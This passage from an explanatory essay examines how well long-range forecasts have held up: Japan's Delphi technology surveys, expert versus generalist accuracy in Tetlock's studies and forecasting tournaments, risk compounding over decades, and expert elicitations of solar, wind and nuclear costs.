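The rates fall steadily from row to row even though all 644 topics had the same 25 years to come true, so the respondents' dates did contain information. The 1977 survey shows the same pattern. Respondents were also good at recognising hopeless ideas. Of the topics that at least 30% of them said would never happen, only 19% in the 1971 survey and 10% in the 1977 survey had come true even partly. They thus discriminated well over 25 years, on the kind of question where Gallup's 1998 poll could not show any discrimination. Some of this may have been easy, since an attentive newspaper reader in 1971 could probably have told a nearly finished technology from a distant one, but nobody tested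 that.

The forecast dates were less accurate. Of the 241 topics that respondents had dated to 1985 or earlier, only 38% had fully come true by 1996, eleven years after the last of those dates. Counting partial successes raises the figure to 77%, which makes the dates look reasonable. Assessors never compared the forecast year with the year a technology arrived because, as Yokoo explains, the latter is sometimes hard to determine.

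Respondents' later answers suggest that many dates were too early. In 1977 they expected that by 1993 there would be a way to stop cancer from spreading. In later surveys, respondents put the date at around 2000, then 2002 or 2005, then 2007 or 2011. Respondents to the ninth survey, published in 2010, expected the technique by 2023 and its general use in clinics by 2032. In each of these surveys, the expected dates were between 13 and 22 years away.

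The same thing happened across the whole field of materials. The fifth and sixth surveys, which ran five years apart, had 51 identical topics on materials. Respondents to the sixth gave a later date for 49 of them, and the average delay was almost six years, so the expected arrival was no nearer than before. This happened even though NISTEP had made the criterion easier to meet by counting a technology that arrived anywhere in the world, not only in Japan. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because a committee has no reason to repeat a topic that has already come true, so the repeated topics are likely to be the slow ones.

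Other technologies arrived early. In the sixth survey, specialists expected scientists to clone livestock from body cells in 2015. Dolly the sheep was a month old when NISTEP sent out the first questionnaire in August 1996, but the Scottish team that cloned her did not announce it until the following February. Yokoo concludes that a median hides the few people who see a breakthrough coming. In the fifth survey, 46 life-science topics had forecast dates after 2010, and 29 of them had at least partly come true by the end of 2009. In energy and space, only one or two had.

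### Are the experts too optimistic?

In the sixth survey, respondents rated their expertise on each topic. "High" meant they were doing research or other work on it. "Medium" meant they had worked on it in the past or knew it from a neighbouring field. "Low" meant they had read technical literature or listened to experts. NISTEP left out the answers of people who chose "none".

Respondents with high expertise expected technologies earlier than respondents as a whole did in all 14 fields. Their average date was 2010.8, compared with 2012.3 for all respondents, a wait of 14.8 years instead of 16.3. The gap was smallest in information technology, at half a year, and largest in the life sciences, at 2.4 years. The difference between high-expertise respondents and everyone else must be slightly larger than these figures, because "all respondents" includes the high-expertise group.

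Tichy's *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight* (working paper 2002, journal article 2004) found the same tendency in a German survey from 1993 and an Austrian one from 1998. Tichy thinks that self-rating is a sound way to select experts, but that those who give themselves the top rating are too optimistic because they are personally involved in the technology and underestimate how hard it is to put into practice and spread. The reasons for failure in Japan only partly fit this explanation. Cost and social obstacles stopped many technologies, but the most common reason by far was technical problems, which experts should understand best.

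Two other explanations are possible. People choose to work on technologies they expect to succeed, so the optimism may come before the expertise. Experts may also know about progress that others haven't heard of. In the autumn of 1996, anyone who knew what the Scottish team had done would have correctly given a much earlier date for cloning than everyone else.

Satoru Kondo and Takeshi Hiromatsu came to nearly the opposite conclusion from Tichy. In *Reliability of the Delphi Forecast of Technology* (1997), they examined Japan's fifth survey and concluded that it would be more reliable if only experts answered. Yet the German survey that Tichy used was identical to Japan's fifth, according to Satoh, Taguchi and Kuwabara in *Japanese and German Technology Forecast Survey (Mini-Delphi)*. Both surveys covered the period to 2020, so most of the outcomes were still unknown when the two studies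 appeared. Tichy could show that top experts were more optimistic than other respondents, but he could hardly show that their forecasts were less accurate.

Whether the experts were further from the truth depends again on whether partial successes count. If a technology must arrive in full, Japanese respondents as a group gave dates that were too early, and the experts, whose dates were earlier still, were probably worse. Experts in the British government's foresight survey of the 1990s seem to have made a similar mistake, since Brandes concluded in 2009 that they had generally been too optimistic. If partial arrival is enough, the experts may have been right in the life sciences, where their dates differed most from everyone else's and many technologies came early. NISTEP could settle this by scoring the high-expertise dates from 1996 separately, now that nearly all of them have passed.

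Delphi panels may be better at predicting whether something will happen than when, as Fye and colleagues found for experts in general. Parente and Anderson-Parente reported in 2011 that 13 of 18 predictions about mental health had held after 30 years. With only 18 predictions, though, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about half to nearly nine in ten.

The surveys give little support to the idea that some distance from a field makes outsiders better forecasters than insiders. The "low" group consisted of people whom specialists had recommended. Most were researchers, and all had at least read the technical literature or heard experts speak, so in Gallup's terms they were all insiders. At most, the results suggest that a panel should include scientists from neighbouring fields as well as people who work on the technology itself.

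Some of the expert groups were also tiny. Only one of the 116 second-round respondents had high expertise on drugs that travel directly to tumour cells, so the "expert" date for that topic was one person's opinion. The average over a thousand topics is much more reliable, but the same few people in each field may account for much of it. Confidence doesn't identify the better forecasters either. *An Analysis of the Reliability of Technology Forecasting Outcomes* (Yoon and Lee, 1998) found that panellists with high expertise in a Korean survey were more confident than those with low expertise, which could reflect better knowledge or simply more faith in what they know.

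Japan's 1977 survey came closer to testing outsiders. A summary from that year, now kept by the science ministry MEXT, indicates that both "generalists" and "specialists" answered the questions about individual technologies. However, NISTEP's later scoring uses a single date for each topic, so it doesn't show which group was more accurate.

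## Generalists and specialists in forecasting tournaments and over 25 years

Researchers have often put the same questions to specialists and to people who know less, though mostly about the near future. Armstrong (1980), in *The Seer-Sucker Theory*, reviewed such comparisons going back to 1930 and advised clients to hire the cheapest expert rather than the best. He argued that some knowledge makes forecasts of change more accurate, but that knowledge beyond a low level, which people can reach quickly, adds little.

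In one experiment, undergraduates, trainee psychologists and psychologists with doctorates listened to ten-minute interviews with three clients and predicted how each client would fill in personality tests. The trainees did as well as the psychologists with doctorates, and both groups did better than the undergraduates. Alfred Cowles checked 90 forecasts of stock market changes that a well-known editor of the *Wall Street Journal* had made, and found that half were right.

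The undergraduates did poorly, so Armstrong's claim does not mean that anyone can forecast as well as an expert. On this view, a physicist or a well-read journalist might forecast progress in batteries as well as a battery chemist, but someone who knows nothing about batteries would do worse.

Most of the evidence concerned patients, personalities and share prices rather than technology. The two studies closest to the subject slightly favoured specialists. In 1950 Abraham Kaplan and colleagues found a small link between expertise and accuracy when 26 social and natural scientists forecast 123 events. In 1976 George Wise examined 1,556 predictions about technology and society that Americans had published between 1890 and 1940, and found that people with experience in the relevant field had done slightly better than outsiders. Armstrong treated both as minor exceptions, but accepted that the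 theory might not hold in every field.

Armstrong also thought experts were useful for judging the current situation. This exception matters a lot for technology, because a forecast can depend on what a laboratory has already achieved, as it did with the cloning of Dolly the sheep.

### *Expert Political Judgment* and its reputation

The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested similar ideas on a much larger scale in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He collected forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. Most forecasts were for one to five years ahead, and the questions covered subjects inside and outside each person's specialty.

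Specialists struggled to forecast better in their own field than professionals from other fields, or to beat simple rules based on how often leaders, policies and economic indicators had changed in the past. Undergraduates who had read only short briefings did clearly worse than the professionals, which fits Armstrong's idea of a minimum level of expertise. Forecasters who drew on many ideas did better than those who explained everything with one, a fault Luu later found in futurists too.

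Commentators often made these results sound worse for experts than they were. As examples, Tetlock and colleagues cite a 2012 *New York Times* article that called political scientists lousy forecasters and a 2016 article in *The Times* by the British politician Michael Gove. The book did not show that experts were no better than chimpanzees throwing darts, as a popular joke has it. It presented no data on forecasts more than five years ahead, so it did not show that they are futile. The people forecasting outside their field were also professionals, so it provided little evidence about the general public.

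### Superforecasters and the "30%" claim

In 2011 IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence services, began a four-year forecasting tournament. Research teams recruited forecasters to put probabilities on hundreds of questions about world events. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021) reports that the questions looked a few weeks to several months ahead. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. Each year its researchers named the most accurate 2% of their forecasters superforecasters and grouped them into elite teams.

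Superforecasters typically stayed in the top 2% of forecasters from one year to the next, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. Luck alone is unlikely to explain this. If 3,000 people had all been guessing, 60 would have made the top 2%, but only about one of them would have done so again the following year. Superforecasters' teammates may have contributed to their results, so this record doesn't measure individual skill alone.

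The project's forecasters already knew more about politics than most people, and the best of them, the superforecasters, knew more still. They also scored higher on intelligence tests, were more open-minded and spent longer on their forecasts. So they had probably passed Armstrong's minimum level of expertise on political questions. This is less certain for AI and climate technology, which superforecasters had to forecast in the 2022 tournament.

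The project is best known for the claim that superforecasters were 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts with access to classified information. The figure appeared in November 2013 in a *Washington Post* column by David Ignatius, who cited a participant in the project. Its origin is unclear. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, point out that fewer than a fifth of the questions in the comparison people usually cite had closed when the column appeared.

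Seth Goldstein, who managed the tournament at IARPA, and his colleagues made that comparison using 139 questions from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. The analysts traded in a classified prediction market, where contracts pay out if an event happens and the price serves as the group's probability. Goldstein's team compared this market with several ways of combining the project's forecasts.

| Good Judgment Project method | Compared with the analysts' market |
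|---|---|
| Best weighted poll | 34.7% more accurate |
| Prediction market | About equally accurate |
| Plain average of forecasters | Notably less accurate |

The 34.7% therefore comes from applying a formula to the forecasts of a mixed group of ordinary forecasters and superforecasters. The formula gave more weight to people with good records, then pushed the combined probability towards 0 or 100%. For example, it might turn a 70% average into 84%. This often helps because each person knows only part of the evidence, so a group that leans one way should usually be more confident than its average member. When both sides used a market, the project's forecasters had no clear advantage.

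The claim that superforecasters had beaten the analysts spread partly because the project's own researchers made it in a 2017 article. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022), a review by two forum users and the consultancy Arb Research, repeated the mistake at first. After a reader checked the data and objected, the review was corrected to credit the project's best method. Superforecasters got their own market in the following year of the project, and it did about as well as the weighted poll. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler treat this as the closest available comparison. It suggests that superforecasters would have beaten the analysts' market, but nobody has compared the two on the same questions.

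The scoring may also have favoured the weighted poll. Some questions could close early if the event happened, and on these the scoring rule rewarded people for overstating probabilities. The project judged its poll forecasters by this rule, but the analysts' market used a different one.

Even a clear win over the analysts would have shown little about specialists. Intelligence analysts usually cover one region or subject, whereas the tournament's questions covered many, so an expert on the Horn of Africa may have been forecasting the price of the rouble. The analysts had also chosen to take part, and *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* (2019) suggests that voluntary participation could have attracted better forecasters.

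The review by technicalities and colleagues found surprisingly few studies that compared skilled forecasters with specialists. In the best of these, forecasters and health professionals performed similarly, and in an unpublished extension the forecasters had an advantage of about 3%. The reviewers were 99% confident that skilled forecasters beat the public, and 95% confident that they beat simple statistical models. The evidence therefore suggests that skilled generalists are about as good as specialists on questions that close within months, but it gives no reason to expect the same of people who answer a telephone poll.

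### Why long-range questions can get better scores

The Good Judgment Project recorded how forecasters' accuracy changed as a question's closing date approached. Open Philanthropy published the results as a chart of discrimination, which is roughly the chance that forecasters gave a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect record scores 1. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters did no better than guessing, but superforecasters did substantially better, and about as well as they did at 125 days. Just before closing, both groups were almost always right.

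A curve like this partly reflects the way tournaments word their questions. Many are about whether something will happen by a given date. Suppose an earthquake has a 20% chance of striking a region in the coming year and is equally likely at any time. If eleven months pass without one, the chance for the remaining month is about 2%. The forecaster can now be much more confident without knowing any more about earthquakes, because most of the year is over.

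The websites PredictionBook and Metaculus, where mostly hobbyists put probabilities on future events, have collected forecasts over longer periods. *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, by niplav, uses about 44,000 forecasts from PredictionBook and 48,000 from Metaculus to calculate how the Brier score changed with the time between forecast and answer. For each extra year, the score got worse by only about 0.005 on Metaculus and got better by about 0.003 on PredictionBook.

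When niplav looked at each question separately, however, forecasts usually became more accurate as the answer approached, on both sites. The two findings can both be true if people ask easier questions about the distant future. Suppose a site has only two questions, and its users get these Brier scores:

| Question | Earlier forecast | Later forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Will the home team win on Saturday? | 0.24 (a week ahead) | 0.20 (an hour ahead) |
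| Will Switzerland join the European Union by 2030? | 0.04 (five years ahead) | 0.01 (one year ahead) |

On each question, the later forecast is better. But if we pool all four forecasts, those made years ahead look far more accurate than those made days ahead, because Swiss membership is easier to predict than a football match. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group disappears or reverses in the combined data.

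The PredictionBook data fit this explanation. Forecasts made less than a year ahead have an average Brier score of 0.162, compared with 0.140 for those made more than five years ahead. Long-range questions are often about whether some dramatic change will happen, and the answer is usually no, so anyone who doubts everything gets a good score. But PredictionBook's users expected more events than happened, much as Gallup's respondents expected too many new technologies by 2025, and the users' bias grew with the time horizon.

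The websites also give a distorted sample of long-range questions, because only answered questions can be scored. A question about whether something will happen by 2050 can be scored before then only if the event has already happened. Few of the many forecasts cover long periods, and half had less than about four months to run.

For the same reason, we can't use these data to determine how far ahead people can forecast. niplav fitted different curves to the same PredictionBook forecasts and estimated that they become no better than guessing after 18 years or after less than a day, depending on the curve. To measure the effect of time, researchers need forecasts about the same subjects over different periods, and a benchmark for how hard each period was to forecast.

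### Nuclear weapons and borders, 25 years later

Tetlock had collected some forecasts of this kind as a sideline to his earlier project. In 1988, 13 people estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates would officially declare that it had nuclear weapons and back the claim with a verifiable test within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 people answered similar questions about nuclear weapons. Another 40 people forecast whether a region would break away and win recognition from at least one other country, or whether a border would move through force or negotiation.

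Tetlock and colleagues scored the forecasts in 2022. They had chosen subjects that change slowly but do change, so that forecasters would have a reasonable chance of showing skill. Including countries such as Iceland and Fiji would have made the nuclear questions too easy. For five of the 42 nuclear questions (12%), the event happened within 25 years: one question on India, which appeared only in the 1988 survey, and two each on Pakistan and North Korea, which appeared in both surveys. For the border questions, the event happened in nine of 40 cases (23%), including the break-up of Sudan and Russia's seizure of Ukrainian territory.

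The table gives Brier scores, so lower is better. "Generalists" are forecasters who did not count as specialists on the subject in question.

| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years | All periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear weapons** | | | | |
| No-change forecast | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| True frequency of change | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Generalists | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.057 |
| Specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.034 |
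| **Borders** | | | | |
| No-change forecast | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| True frequency of change | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Generalists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.092 |
| Specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.097 |

Always forecasting no change gives a score equal to the share of questions on which change occurred. Since most things stayed the same, that score is much harder to beat than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. Forecasting the true frequency of change on every question gives a score that is harder still to beat.

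At 25 years the generalists, none of whom specialised in the subject they were forecasting, beat both benchmarks on both subjects. Their errors were about a third smaller than those of the no-change forecast. The five-year nuclear scores are much less informative because only one event, Pakistan's 1998 tests, came within five years of a forecast.

### Where specialists had an advantage

On nuclear weapons, specialists did better than generalists mainly at telling likely cases from unlikely ones. Their discrimination was 0.046, twice the generalists' 0.023, and both groups were well calibrated. Specialists had given an average probability of 72% to the countries that declared nuclear weapons within 25 years and 9% to the rest, while generalists had given 52% and 13%. Specialists also raised fewer false alarms, even though they might have an interest in exaggerating the danger they study. When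 they put the chance of a country going nuclear above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for generalists.

The specialists had no such advantage in forecasting border changes. They gave the changes that happened within 25 years an average probability of 37%, slightly less than the generalists' 41%, and both groups gave 14% to changes that didn't happen.

One plausible reason is that there is more solid knowledge to learn about nuclear weapons than about secession. A bomb requires known materials and skills, and outsiders can look for signs of a programme. Nobody has a comparable list of requirements for a successful secession. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that a few questions might reproduce the specialists' forecasts: whether a country has an active weapons programme, whether it feels its existence is under threat, whether allies could reassure it, and whether others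 could pressure or pay it to stop. One forecaster in 1997 reasoned roughly this way, worried most about South Asia and North Korea, and thought North Korea was 5 to 10 years from a bomb. North Korea first tested one nine years later.

If the specialists did better because they asked a few good questions, generalists given the same questions might have done nearly as well. Nobody tested this. Knowing the answer would be useful for technology polls, because a pollster can explain in a few minutes whether a device already works and what obstacles remain.

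Errors also grew 2.5 times as fast on borders as on nuclear weapons, by 0.005 a year compared with 0.002. The greater number of border changes does not fully explain this. If forecasters had simply given the true frequency of change, their scores would have worsened by 0.08 on both subjects between 5 and 25 years. Their actual scores worsened by less than that on nuclear weapons and by slightly more on borders. At 10 years, their errors on borders were about a third smaller than the true-frequency rule's, but at 25 years only about an eighth smaller. How fast accuracy falls therefore depends on the subject, even over the same years and with many of the same forecasters.

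Tetlock and colleagues fitted curves to these results and extrapolated them. On borders, projected accuracy falls to the level of a coin toss soon after 50 years, while specialists' projected accuracy on nuclear weapons is still well above that level at 100 years. But each curve is based on only three time horizons, and a coin toss may not be the right benchmark for forecasts that far ahead.

### How much 47 forecasters can show

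The samples were tiny, with no more than 11 specialists answering any one set of questions. The generalists were highly educated, so a random sample of the public might have done much worse. Forecasters also had to work fast. The nuclear questions called for 63 estimates (21 candidates over three periods), and most people finished them in about an hour. Working this fast probably made everyone less accurate, but it might have hurt specialists more if they had relevant knowledge that took time to use.

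The outcomes were also fewer than they look. Tetlock and colleagues tested the specialists' advantage on 126 combinations of country and period, and found that chance would produce such a difference less than one time in a thousand. But a country that goes nuclear within 10 years has also done so within 25, and only three countries went nuclear at all. Two of them were closely linked. India held its 1998 tests weeks after an election brought a new government to power, and Pakistan replied with its own tests the same month. With a different election result, a forecaster who had given Pakistan a 70% chance might have scored 0.49 on that question instead of 0.09.

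The specialists' advantage did survive several other checks. It held when Tetlock and colleagues scored only the three countries that went nuclear, and when they added the most suspicious of the others, such as Iran and Libya. It grew slightly when they scored Iran as if it had got the bomb, because specialists had taken that possibility more seriously than generalists had.

Some of the border results are open to question. Tetlock and colleagues count a secession from Ethiopia among the nine changes, although Eritrea had already become independent in 1993. When they reversed their verdict on the Ethiopia-Eritrea border as a check, the scores barely changed.

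Forecasters could answer only in steps of 10 percentage points and were told to round down to zero if they thought the chance was closer to zero than to 10%. As a result, 65% of all answers were zero. This rounding hardly affects the Brier score, since someone who believes there is a 4% chance but has to answer zero loses only 0.0016 on average. But the rounded answers can't show whether forecasters could distinguish a 1% risk from a 4% one, which matters a great deal for rare disasters.

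Sceptics can also object that Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects during a fairly calm period, as the researchers admit. Building a nuclear bomb takes technical skill, but countries had been doing it since 1945, so the forecasters had to predict who would adopt an existing technology, not whether anyone would invent a new one. Their success therefore does not answer Popper's objection.

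### How risks add up over decades

A forecast for 25 or 40 years should fit the same person's forecast for the next few years. If an event has a chance *f* of happening in any one year, and each year is independent of the others, the chance of its happening at least once in *T* years is

P = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*.

Here 1 − *f* is the chance of getting through one year without the event. Raising it to the power *T* gives the chance of getting through all *T* years without it, and subtracting that from 1 gives the chance that the event happens. At 1% a year, the chance of getting through 40 years without the event is 0.99^40, or 67%, so the chance that it happens is 33%.

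People often use one of two shortcuts. Some add the yearly chances together, which double-counts futures in which the event happens in two different years. Others give the average yearly chance for the whole period, as though the period's length made no difference.

| Chance each year | Correct chance over 40 years | Adding | Averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.9% | 4% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 33% | 40% | 1% |
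| 3% | 70% | 120% | 3% |

Adding works well enough for very small risks but soon gives impossible answers. Averaging always gives an answer that is too low, and over 40 years that answer is badly wrong.

The same arithmetic applies to inventions. Someone who thinks a technology has a 10% chance of arriving in the next five years, and sees no reason for the odds to change, should give it a 57% chance of arriving within 40 years. A respondent who answers "very unlikely" for both periods has probably not thought about the difference. But the formula assumes that the yearly chance is known and constant. If the yearly chance is equally likely to be zero (because the technology is impossible) or 2%, it still averages 1%, but the chance over 40 years is 28% rather than the 33% that a constant 1% would give.

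The forecasters in the 25-year study took time into account. On average, they raised their probabilities by 4 percentage points between 5 and 10 years and by another 8 points between 10 and 25 years. Their answers differed from the correct formula by an average of 8 points, compared with 10 for simple addition. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because both rules give zero at every horizon for anyone whose five-year answer was zero. Someone who rounded a 4% chance down to zero should still have given about 18% for 25 years, but that answer would wrongly count as inconsistent under the formula.

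Forecasters who started at 10% or more usually raised their estimates too little for longer periods. If the risk was constant, a 10% chance over 5 years should have become 19% over 10 years and 41% over 25. Specialists on nuclear weapons came closest to these figures. Tetlock and colleagues suspect people struggle to move away from their first number, though some forecasters may have had good reasons to think the risk would fall.

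In 1997 Tetlock also asked about the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years. The rows labelled "constant risk" show what each group's first answer would imply if the risk stayed the same.

| | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists on nuclear weapons | 5% | 11% | 29% | 40% |
| Constant risk | 5% | 12% | 23% | 40% |
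| Generalists | 13% | 18% | 30% | 42% |
| Constant risk | 13% | 29% | 50% | 75% |

The specialists' averages are very close to what a constant risk would give. The generalists' averages started much higher but reached almost the same figure for 100 years, so they rose far too slowly for a constant risk. Disagreement within the group could explain some of this. If half the generalists had thought the risk was zero and the other half had given 26% for the first ten years, their average would have started at 13% and could never have risen above 50%, even if each person's answers were consistent.

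Nobody used a nuclear weapon in combat between 1997 and 2022, so the specialists got better scores on both the 10-year and 25-year forecasts. But this was one question with one outcome. If someone had used one before 2007, the generalists would have had the better (lower) score, 0.73 against the specialists' 0.85, because they took the danger more seriously.

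## Expert elicitation of future solar, wind and nuclear costs

Energy researchers question specialists more thoroughly than Tetlock did, because governments use the results to decide which technologies to support. Over the past two decades they have run more than twenty formal elicitations on the future cost of solar panels, wind turbines, nuclear reactors and other technologies, some extending to 2050. Nearly all the respondents were specialists, so the results show how well careful elicitation works with people who know the technology. Enough time has passed to check some of their answers.

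### How researchers run an elicitation

The first step is to choose the experts. Verdolini, Anadón and colleagues (2018), in *Future Prospects for Energy Technologies*, found that panels ranged from 3 to 163 people. After the first three or four, each extra expert adds little, because specialists in one technology share many of their errors. A panel therefore gains more from including a manufacturer, a university scientist and a government official than from ten more scientists.

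The researchers then define the quantity, which should pass what decision analysts call the clarity test, meaning that everyone could agree on the answer once the year arrives. "What will solar panels sell for in 2050, in today's dollars per watt?" comes much closer to passing than "Will solar power be cheap in 2050?" Many studies ask for the levelised cost, which is the total cost of building and running a plant over its lifetime divided by the electricity it produces. Policymakers find this figure useful, but few people are good at both the engineering and the economics needed to estimate it. Researchers must also tell the experts what to assume about the rest of the world, such as how much governments will spend on research, so that the experts don't have to guess that too.

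Experts then receive a briefing on common biases. *Quantifying the effects of expert selection and elicitation design on experts' confidence* (Nemet, Anadon and Verdolini, 2016) describes an online survey about nuclear power in which experts first saw a chart of how badly scientists had judged their own uncertainty about the speed of light. The experts then gave a very high and a very low cost before a middle one, because people who start with a best guess tend to stay too close to it. Finally, they had to imagine ways the true cost could fall outside their range. The order may matter less than the designers hoped. In experiments published in 2020, giving a range first had no significant effect on best guesses in eight of nine tests and did not improve the calibration of the ranges.

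Good interviewers also ask for reasons, such as what keeps reactors from getting cheaper, so that others can see what an estimate depends on. They check for consistency by asking the same thing in two ways. Someone whose median estimate is 50 cents, but who gives only a 20% chance of a price below that, has given contradictory answers and can revise them. This takes time, and Verdolini and colleagues found that only 18% of studies asked for both costs and probabilities.

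The last step is to combine the answers. If three experts put the chance of a price below some level at 10%, 30% and 80%, weighting them equally gives a combined chance of 40%. This simple average performs quite well, but it hides how strongly one expert disagrees with the others. Granger Morgan, who helped develop these methods, therefore prefers to show decision makers each expert's answer separately. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed an alternative that weights experts by their answers to test questions. Resources, a magazine about environmental economics, describes a panel on foodborne illness that used 14 such questions.

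### How often a range should miss

Suppose an expert sees a 10% chance that solar panels will cost less than $0.40 per watt in 2030 and a 10% chance that they will cost more than $1.00. The expert's 10th to 90th percentile range is then $0.40 to $1.00, with an 80% chance that the price will fall inside it. If a well-calibrated expert gives 100 such ranges, about 10 outcomes will fall below their range and about 10 above. If 40 fall outside, the ranges are too narrow and the expert is overconfident.

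On 14 test questions, a well-calibrated expert should miss about three times. An expert who misses eight is almost certainly overconfident, since a well-calibrated one would do that badly only about once in 400 attempts. Missing none is also slightly suspicious, because a well-calibrated expert would do so only 4% of the time. Cooke's method turns this kind of calculation into a calibration score and multiplies it by a score for how narrow the expert's ranges are. Experts with very poor calibration can get no weight.

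Verdolini and colleagues report that such weights can improve considerably on a plain average, but that suitable test questions for long-term forecasts are hard to find. Researchers must be able to check the answers soon, so they have to ask about the recent past or the near future, and good calibration on those questions may not carry over to forecasts for 2050.

### Solar panels

In 2007, Curtright, Morgan and Keith asked 18 specialists about the price of solar modules, which are the panels without the wiring and other equipment (*Expert Assessments of Future Photovoltaic Technologies*, 2008). Bulk buyers were then paying around $3.50 per watt. The researchers asked how likely the price was to fall to $0.30, roughly the level at which they thought solar could compete as a bulk source of low-carbon electricity. The first respondents said this was "way too low", so the researchers added an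 easier target of $1.20.

All 18 experts gave at least a 70% chance that solar module prices would fall to $1.20 by 2030. Only seven thought prices were more likely than not to reach $0.30 by 2030, and ten thought so for 2050. Curtright and colleagues concluded that solar might have difficulty competing with other large-scale, low-carbon sources "in the next 40 years".

World module prices fell below $1.20 by 2012 and below $0.30 around 2020. By 2024, Chinese manufacturers with too much capacity were selling modules for about $0.10. Six of the experts had examined crystalline silicon, the standard material, in detail, and each had given an "absolute lowest" price for 2030 under several government policies. The lowest of these figures was $0.20.

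Someone who knew nothing about solar cells could have done better than many of these specialists by extending the price trend. Module prices had fallen almost tenfold since the early 1980s, or about 9% a year. At that rate, they would fall from $3.50 in 2007 to about $0.40 in 2030 and $0.30 by about 2034. This forecast is still too cautious, but it is much closer to what happened than those of the eight experts who thought prices had no better than even odds of reaching $0.30 by 2050. The specialists had reason to distrust the trend, because prices had hardly fallen for a decade. Curtright and colleagues suggested that a silicon shortage might be responsible, or that progress was slowing as the industry matured. The shortage ended, and prices fell faster than before.

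Unforeseeable discoveries explain little of the failure. Curtright and colleagues thought that prices below $1 would probably require a new class of devices, but manufacturers achieved them with ordinary silicon by producing enormous quantities. Most of the experts correctly judged that subsidies for installing panels would cut prices more than research would. However, they considered a scenario with ten times as much installation, and the solar capacity installed each year has grown more than two hundredfold since 2007. Part of the error therefore came from the scenarios the researchers asked about.

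Experts may also hesitate to forecast a dramatic fall in costs, even when past prices suggest one. Ajay Gambhir, a researcher who has studied these forecasts, told Quartz that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" for predicting an 80% drop in ten years. This could explain why forecasters have kept overestimating costs. According to *Clean technology cost projections*, a recent collection of cost data, many projections are still too pessimistic, especially for solar panels and batteries.

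### Wind farms

In 2015, Ryan Wiser of Berkeley Lab in the United States led the largest of these elicitations, a survey of 163 wind specialists about turbines on land, turbines fixed to the seabed and floating turbines (Wiser, Jenni and colleagues, 2016, *Expert Elicitation Survey on Future Wind Energy Costs*). The specialists' middle estimates were that levelised costs would fall by 24 to 30% by 2030 and by 35 to 41% by 2050, depending on the type of turbine (Berkeley Lab, 2016).

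The team repeated the survey five years later and checked the first survey's forecasts against actual costs. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (Wiser, Rand and colleagues, 2021) found that costs had fallen by 28 to 36% on land and 28 to 49% at sea between 2014 and 2019. In five years, costs had fallen at least about as much as the experts had expected over 16 years. They were even below the typical expert's low-cost estimate, and there was supposed to be only a 10% chance of that.

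An outcome with a 10% chance is not very surprising on its own, and the results on land and at sea are not independent, since both types of wind farm benefited from low interest rates and larger turbines. The experts had expected turbines to grow, but not so quickly. In the first five years, turbines grew by almost half as much as the experts had expected over 16 years. Governments had also begun to award contracts by auction instead of paying fixed prices, which put developers under pressure to cut costs. Wiser and colleagues had told respondents to ignore changes in interest rates and material prices, but they calculate that allowing for these would reduce the gap for wind on land by only about 5% of the cost of wind power there.

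Trend extrapolation would not have helped here. Analysts usually extrapolate energy costs with a learning curve, also called Wright's law, which assumes that cost falls by a fixed share each time the total amount ever built doubles:

cost = starting cost × (1 − *r*)^*d*,

where *r* is the share, called the learning rate, and *d* is the number of doublings. With a learning rate of 20%, three doublings reduce the cost to 51% of its starting level. The historical learning rate for wind on land was 10 to 20%. Capacity grew by roughly 70% between 2014 and 2019, about three-quarters of a doubling, so the curve would have predicted a fall of only about 8 to 16%. At sea it would have done worse, because costs there had risen between 2000 and 2014. The experts at least foresaw that they would start to fall.

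For offshore wind, the more accurate forecasts tended to come from a group that the researchers had identified in advance as leading experts. For onshore wind, they tended to come from people who knew the whole system rather than just one component, and from people who knew several regions. Accuracy did not depend on whether someone worked for a company, a university or a government. The most accurate forecasters were also more optimistic and gave wider ranges, but this was partly inevitable because costs fell further than almost everyone expected.

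In the 2020 survey, 140 specialists expected costs to fall by 17 to 35% by 2035 and by 37 to 49% by 2050. These percentages are similar to those from 2015, but they apply to a much lower starting cost, so the new estimates for 2050 are about half the old ones. The specialists kept roughly the same rate of decline despite the lower starting cost, much as Japan's Delphi respondents kept postponing their date for stopping the spread of cancer.

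The second wind survey could be wrong in the opposite direction. Interest rates and material prices rose sharply after 2021, and developers cancelled several American offshore projects in 2023 because they would have lost money. A five-year check can reveal a surprise, but we can't use it to judge whether the 2050 forecasts are too high.

### Nuclear reactors

Nuclear experts probably made the opposite mistake and were too optimistic. In the elicitations that Verdolini and colleagues compared, the middle estimates for 2030 were close to the average cost in 2010, and many of the experts' high estimates were above it. Past costs had mostly risen, so extending the trend would have given higher middle estimates.

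The reactors that Western countries have finished since then support the trend. Two at the Vogtle plant in Georgia cost more than twice their original budget and started about seven years late. France connected its Flamanville reactor to the grid in 2024, twelve years late and at about four times the original estimate. China and South Korea have built reactors much more cheaply, but in most of the elicitations, American and European experts estimated costs for their own regions. Scoring the forecasts fairly will require waiting until 2030 and comparing each one with costs in the region it covered.

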